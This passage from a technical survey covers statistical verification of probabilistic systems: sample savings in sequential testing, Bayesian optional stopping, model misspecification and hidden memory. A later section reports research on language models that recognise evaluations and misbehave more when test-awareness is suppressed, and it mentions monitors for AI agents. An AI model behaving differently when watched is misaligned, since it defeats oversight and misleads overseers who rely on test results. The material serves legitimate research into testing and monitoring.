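### How Kueffner and colleagues measured the 50-fold saving

Kueffner and colleagues measured the average 50-fold saving on standard benchmark models, running each method ten times per model. They counted the samples each method needed for its estimate to reach a required precision. For each model, they divided each method's count by the best method's count, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all models. The baseline, their corrected version of a 2019 method, had a mean of 50.

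That score compares the baseline with whichever method was best on each model, and no single method was best on all models. The value test scored 1.3, so its average advantage over the baseline is about $50/1.3\approx38$. The best of the other variants that recalculate only between batches scored 5.9, and the value test's advantage over that variant is a factor of about 4.5. That variant also divides its error allowance correctly, so the smaller factor is the better estimate of what the new methods add to a well-built older one.

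Other choices affect the figure too. The baseline's batches are 1,000 times as large as those of the other batch variants, so it has fewer opportunities to stop. A run that exceeded 120 seconds counted as twice the worst result for that model. The required precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.9, and an answer within 0.9 of the true probability gives almost no information. The saving is real, but a tester who has a different model and needs a precise answer should not expect a factor of 50.

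### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian tester can object that these methods are unnecessary, because $C$ means the same thing however the tester decided to stop. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three versions of this claim.

The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. The data determine whether the rule stops, so given the data, stopping has probability 1 under every parameter value and cancels out of Bayes' rule. A tester who planned ten tests and one who stopped after ten because the results looked good therefore report the same $C$ from the same data. A frequentist error rate does depend on the stopping rule, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) compares ignoring the rule when calculating that rate to making up data.

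The posterior is also calibrated. If systems are drawn from the prior, 95% of those for which the tester reports $C=0.95$ satisfy the property. This is true for each possible data set separately, so it remains true when a stopping rule selects some of them. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by Rouder with 40,000 experiments that stopped at odds of 10 to 1 either way or after 25 samples. The reported odds matched the actual proportions as closely as they did with a fixed sample size.

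The last claim, about error rates, is only partly true. When the hypothesis under test is a single parameter value, the Bayes factor (the factor by which the data multiply the odds) behaves like the gambler's wealth. The betting test above is a Bayes factor, and its error guarantee is exact. But "the property fails" covers many parameter values, so the guarantee applies only to the error rate averaged over the prior.

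For the docking vehicle with uniform priors, $C$ starts at 0.16, or odds of about 0.19 to 1. Reaching $C=0.95$ requires odds of 19 to 1, so the data must multiply the odds by 100. If unsafe vehicles are distributed according to the prior, at most 1% of them will therefore ever reach $C=0.95$, even with unlimited testing. An individual unsafe vehicle just over the limit can have a much higher chance of reaching it.

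A small case shows how much higher the error rate can be. Let the property be $\theta\ge0.5$, with a uniform prior, and let the true value be just below 0.5, so that the property fails. Four successes in the first four tests, six in the first seven or eight in the first ten are each enough to raise $C$, the posterior probability that the property holds, to at least 0.95. A tester who checks $C$ after every test, stops when it reaches 0.95 or 0.05, and runs at most ten tests wrongly reports "holds" in 11% of series, compared with 5.5% for a tester who always runs ten tests and checks only at the end. Without a limit on the number of tests, the first tester's error rate approaches one half as $\theta$ approaches 0.5. The average error rate over all failing systems stays below $1/19$, because few systems drawn from the prior lie that close to the threshold.

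Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian properties are adequate for exploratory work, but that most researchers would want more when the stakes are high because they rarely believe their priors fully. All three claims also hold only if the prior is fixed in advance. Some standard default priors depend on the sampling plan, and with those even independence from the stopping rule fails.

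Guaranteeing the error rate for every system takes many samples near the threshold. For a single probability $\theta$ at distance $d$ from 0.5, the lower bound is about $\ln(1/\delta)/(2d^2)$, and its average over a uniform prior is infinite. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) reports the same for the related task of finding the best of several options. If only the average error has to stay below $\delta$, the expected number of samples is finite because the tester can guess for the hardest systems, but it grows at least in proportion to $1/\delta$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$. With $\delta=0.01$ and a uniform prior, 2% of systems have $\theta$ within 0.01 of 0.5. Guessing for all of them gives the wrong verdict about half the time, which brings the average error to about 0.01 even if every other verdict is correct.

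A tester can choose actions with a Bayesian criterion and use a confidence sequence to decide when the evidence is sufficient for a verdict, because the sequence remains valid under any rule that picks the next action from past results. With a poor prior, the tester needs more samples, but the error rate does not rise above $\delta$. If the budget runs out before the evidence is sufficient, the tester can still report $C$ together with the prior, but has no guaranteed verdict.

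## What the verdict assumes about the system

A poor test plan wastes tests but leaves the confidence $C$ valid. A wrong model is more serious because it can push $C$ towards 1 for a system that violates the property, and collecting more data then makes the error worse. Wijesuriya and Abate assume that the real system is one of the candidates in the parametric MDP, and that every probability without a parameter is exactly right. Error guarantees don't need a prior, but they also hold only if the system behaves as the model allows.

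### One parameter for two different actions

Suppose the model again gives both charging stations the same miss probability $\theta$, but low sun dazzles the camera at the second station, so the real vehicle misses 30% of its attempts at the first and 70% at the second. The requirement is that the vehicle miss at most half of its attempts, whichever station it uses. The feasible set for $\theta$ is $[0,0.5]$, but the real vehicle violates the requirement at the second station.

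With a uniform prior, six misses in 20 attempts at the first station give $C=0.96$, while 14 misses in 20 attempts at the second give $C=0.04$. Further tests at the same station push $C$ towards 1 if it is the first and towards 0 if it is the second. Because the model treats the stations as interchangeable, they score equally under every criterion for choosing tests. The choice of station, and therefore the verdict, may then depend on the order in which the software lists the actions.

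Dividing the tests doesn't solve the problem. If a share $w$ of the attempts is made at the first station, the posterior concentrates on $0.7-0.4w$, so $C$ approaches 1 when $w$ is above one half and 0 when it is below. This follows from a classical result, cited by Murjani and Patel, that when every candidate is wrong, the posterior concentrates on those closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Which candidates are closest depends on where the data come from.

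Wijesuriya and Abate suggest that a $C$ of 0.5 after a lot of data may indicate a poor parametric model, which the tester could then adjust. In this example, $C$ could be near 0.5 after a lot of data only if the tester divided the attempts equally. Even then, it could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, as it does for a correct model whose true parameter is at the edge of the feasible set. A $C$ near 0.5 is a reason to examine the model, but a $C$ near 0 or 1 isn't evidence that the model is right.

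A better check compares separate counts for the two stations. With uniform priors throughout, six misses in 20 attempts at one station and 14 in 20 at the other are 8.5 times as probable under two separate parameters as under a shared one. With 12 and 28 misses in 40 attempts each, the factor is 166. This check requires data from both stations, so the plan has to reserve some tests that look redundant under the model.

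The tester can also include the model with separate parameters as a second candidate. If its prior probability is 5%, its posterior probability is 31% after 20 attempts per station and 90% after 40. Murjani and Patel show why a small prior probability is much better than none. They compared 229 possible memory structures for a small system, using a prior based on a wrong description of it. When this prior gave the true structure zero probability, the posterior never converged on it. Mixing in any positive share of a uniform prior let the posterior recover.

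### Transitions missing from the model

A wrong constant can distort the verdict as much as a wrongly shared parameter. Suppose the model takes a 2% collision rate for towing from old records, but a new crew collides 30% of the time. If docking misses 20% of the time, a controller that always aborts after a miss collides with probability 0.06, above the limit of 0.05. The model puts this probability at 0.004, and no data can correct it because the constant has no counts to update. Ten trial tows would probably expose the error, since the chance that all ten are safe is under 3%.

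Rare transitions that the model omits are harder to find. Say a retry jams the steering with probability 0.0001, and a jammed vehicle always collides. The chance of seeing no jam in $n$ retries is $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% only when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 30{,}000.$$

The omission matters more the longer the system runs. If a run contains at most $k$ retries, a missing transition of probability $p$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most $kp$. For the vehicle's six-step runs, this bound is less than 0.001. But over 10,000 retries, the steering would jam with probability 0.63.

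Properties without a time limit have no such protection. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance on each toss, and 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails is enough to distinguish the two cases.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, turn this observation into a theorem. They ask whether a given policy reaches a target with probability 1 when the transition probabilities are unknown. As proof, they look for a ranking certificate, which assigns each state a non-negative number that falls by at least a fixed amount on average at every step outside the target. Because the number can't go below zero, the system must eventually reach the target with probability 1.

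Their counterexample needs only three states. From the middle state, the system moves to the target with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays where it is. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, the system reaches the target with certainty, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, it never does. The data look the same in both cases until the move occurs, so a method that is right with probability $1-\delta$ needs at least

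$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

samples when every run passes through the middle state. This number grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. No sample size calculated from the number of states, the number of actions and $\delta$ is therefore sufficient for every system. The same holds for checking a certificate that someone else has supplied.

### Extra knowledge that restores guarantees

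The obstacle disappears if the tester knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on every non-zero transition probability. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, a tester who has taken an action 299 times without seeing a particular transition can exclude it with 95% confidence. If 1,000 possible transitions might be missing and the total error probability for excluding them all must stay within 5%, the tester needs 986 such trials for each.

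Certifying that the system reaches a target requires estimating the transition probabilities as well as observing every transition, because the certificate's average decrease depends on both. Akshay and colleagues learn an approximate model and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate. Let $B$ be the largest of these numbers and $\eta$ the total error in the learned probabilities. The certificate is valid for the real system if $\eta B<1$.

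To guarantee this in advance, they require

$$\eta<\frac{(p_{\min}/2)^D}{D},$$

where $D$ is the largest number of moves that any state needs to reach the target. For $p_{\min}=0.1$ and $D=5$, the total error has to be below $6\times10^{-8}$. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so this takes on the order of $10^{14}$ samples.

The condition is much stricter than necessary. On seven small models, $\eta B$ was below 1 in only four, but the certificate was valid in all seven. In a model with 100 states, a single rare transition raised $B$ to 10,667 without invalidating the certificate. Akshay and colleagues produced each "true" model by perturbing the learned one, so the experiment measures how strict the condition is, not how many samples it would take to learn a good enough model.

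Kueffner and colleagues describe other ways to deal with unknown transitions. One earlier method uses $p_{\min}$ and limits on the numbers of states and actions, but it needs an enormous number of samples even for toy examples. Another uses the system's mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting state to have little effect on where the system is likely to be. A mixing time calculated in advance can be exponential in the size of the model, so this method can also need very large samples. The standard approach is to reserve part of the error allowance for learning which transitions exist, then treat the set of transitions as known.

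This approach usually also relies on a $p_{\min}$, which testing cannot confirm. The value follows from the program code for a protocol that flips fair coins, but for a vehicle on a real floor it is an engineering judgement and should be stated in the reported verdict.

### Hidden memory

In an MDP, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the docking vehicle's motor overheats during a retry and stays hot until a reset. The vehicle collides with probability 0.05 on the first retry in a run and 0.5 on every later one. Docking misses 40% of the time.

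A tester who resets the vehicle after each retry sees only first retries. The estimate of $\theta_2$ approaches 0.05, which gives a collision probability of 0.032 if the vehicle always retries. This is below the limit of 0.05, so $C$ approaches 1. In use, the vehicle keeps retrying without a reset, and its real collision probability is 0.115.

No amount of this data can reveal the problem. Murjani and Patel prove the general result for pairs of models with finite hidden memory. If both models assign the same probability to every history that a test policy can produce, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds at every sample size, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is always 1. A tester who gives the overheating model a 10% chance before testing will still give it 10% after a million runs. A confidence that takes both models into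 account therefore levels off at about 0.9.

Visiting every state does not prevent this. In Murjani and Patel's T-maze, only running can distinguish the model with memory of the first observation ("left" or "right") from the model without it. A policy that always waits reaches both memory states of the model with memory, each with probability 1/2, but the odds between the two models never change. Waiting once and then running can settle the question, because seeing "left" first and "right" after the run has probability 0 under the model with memory and 1/4 under the other.

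Their algorithm PEC, which also gives the lookahead a planner needs, checks whether a test policy has this weakness. It follows both models in parallel from their initial states, taking only actions that the policy can take. For every pair of states it reaches, it compares the models' predictions for each of those actions. If the predictions never differ, the policy cannot distinguish the models. Otherwise, PEC returns the nearest pair of states and the action for which the predictions differ. Running PEC again with all available actions finds the missing experiment, which for the docking vehicle is a second retry without a reset.

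PEC agreed with a brute-force comparison on all 3,700 pairs of models that Murjani and Patel tried. Checking about a million pairs of states took 4.65 seconds. When the probabilities are estimated from data, an exact comparison would almost always find a difference, so they add a tolerance. A suitable tolerance exists once the largest estimation error is below a quarter of the smallest real difference between the models' predictions.

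PEC needs both models in advance, so it cannot detect a kind of memory nobody has thought of. A tester can look for unexpected memory by splitting the counts for an action according to what happened earlier in the run. If second retries collide much more often than first ones, a single $\theta_2$ cannot describe both. Comparing early and late runs can reveal wear, which a reset doesn't clear. Both comparisons need varied histories, and a plan that always repeats the same efficient sequence doesn't produce them.

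### Policies that recognise tests

A learned policy may behave differently in tests and in use if its inputs let it tell the two apart. The hypothesis that it behaves the same in use and the hypothesis that it behaves worse can predict identical test results. When they do, the frozen-odds theorem applies here too, and more tests of the same kind leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged.

Recent language models can often tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models ranked the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the results do not show how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

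The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in at least one case an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

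A policy that recognises 90% of tests and treats the other 10% like real use can fail up to ten times as often in use as in tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check for such recognition, which compares how often the model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary traffic. A higher rate in evaluations suggests that they look artificial, but similar rates do not prove that the model fails to recognise them. Tests chosen to be informative may be especially easy to recognise, because they tend to create unusual situations.

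The worst-case reading of a property avoids this problem because it requires only the environment to behave the same in tests and in use. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes verification systems of this kind, in which the language model may choose any available action. However, a capable agent with many tools can nearly always cause a failure by some sequence of actions, so the worst-case verdict will often be "fails".

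### Neural controllers and language-model agents

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to verify a neural controller or a language-model agent with tests chosen for their effect on $C$, or with a Bayes-adaptive plan. The closest application is the monitoring tool in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The states of its learned Markov chain are combinations of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and if this falls below a threshold, the tool adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

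In household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. These results show that the warnings are useful, but they do not establish how often the verdict is wrong. For an autonomous-driving system, Wang, Wei and colleagues used 30 traces per scenario, which they describe as well below what a formal guarantee requires. The required sample size grows with the square of a quantity that reaches $10^7$ to $10^8$ in driving.

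The tool also relies on several of the assumptions above. A language-model agent chooses actions based on its whole history, but the learned chain uses only the current situation. To allow for unseen transitions, the tool adds one imaginary observation of every transition that its hand-written rules permit, so its predictions still depend on those rules being complete. It samples tasks uniformly by default. A natural next step would be to choose the tasks that would give the most information about the unsafe transitions.

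Gross and colleagues check language-model policies exactly in known environments, so they do not need to design tests. Their verdict applies only to the random seeds they fixed, because the same model could choose other actions with different seeds.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural control. The method learns the last layer of a network that predicts the system's behaviour, respects safety limits while exploring, and stops exploring once the controller performs nearly as well as one with full knowledge. It therefore collects only the data its goal requires, but its goal is to control the system well, not to reach a verdict on a property.

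Other work chooses tests for language models adaptively, without modelling states and actions. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates average performance by labelling a small set of test items, selected using a classical rule that assigns more samples to groups with noisier results. An average over separate items gives little information about failures that build up over many steps.

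*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that produced no failure in five attempts but do fail under more sampling. After five safe answers, a prompt's failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The paper ranks the prompts by their text and their similarity to others, then retests the top 10%. This found 25% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model and 19% for a Gemma model, while retesting a random 10% of prompts would be expected to find 10%.
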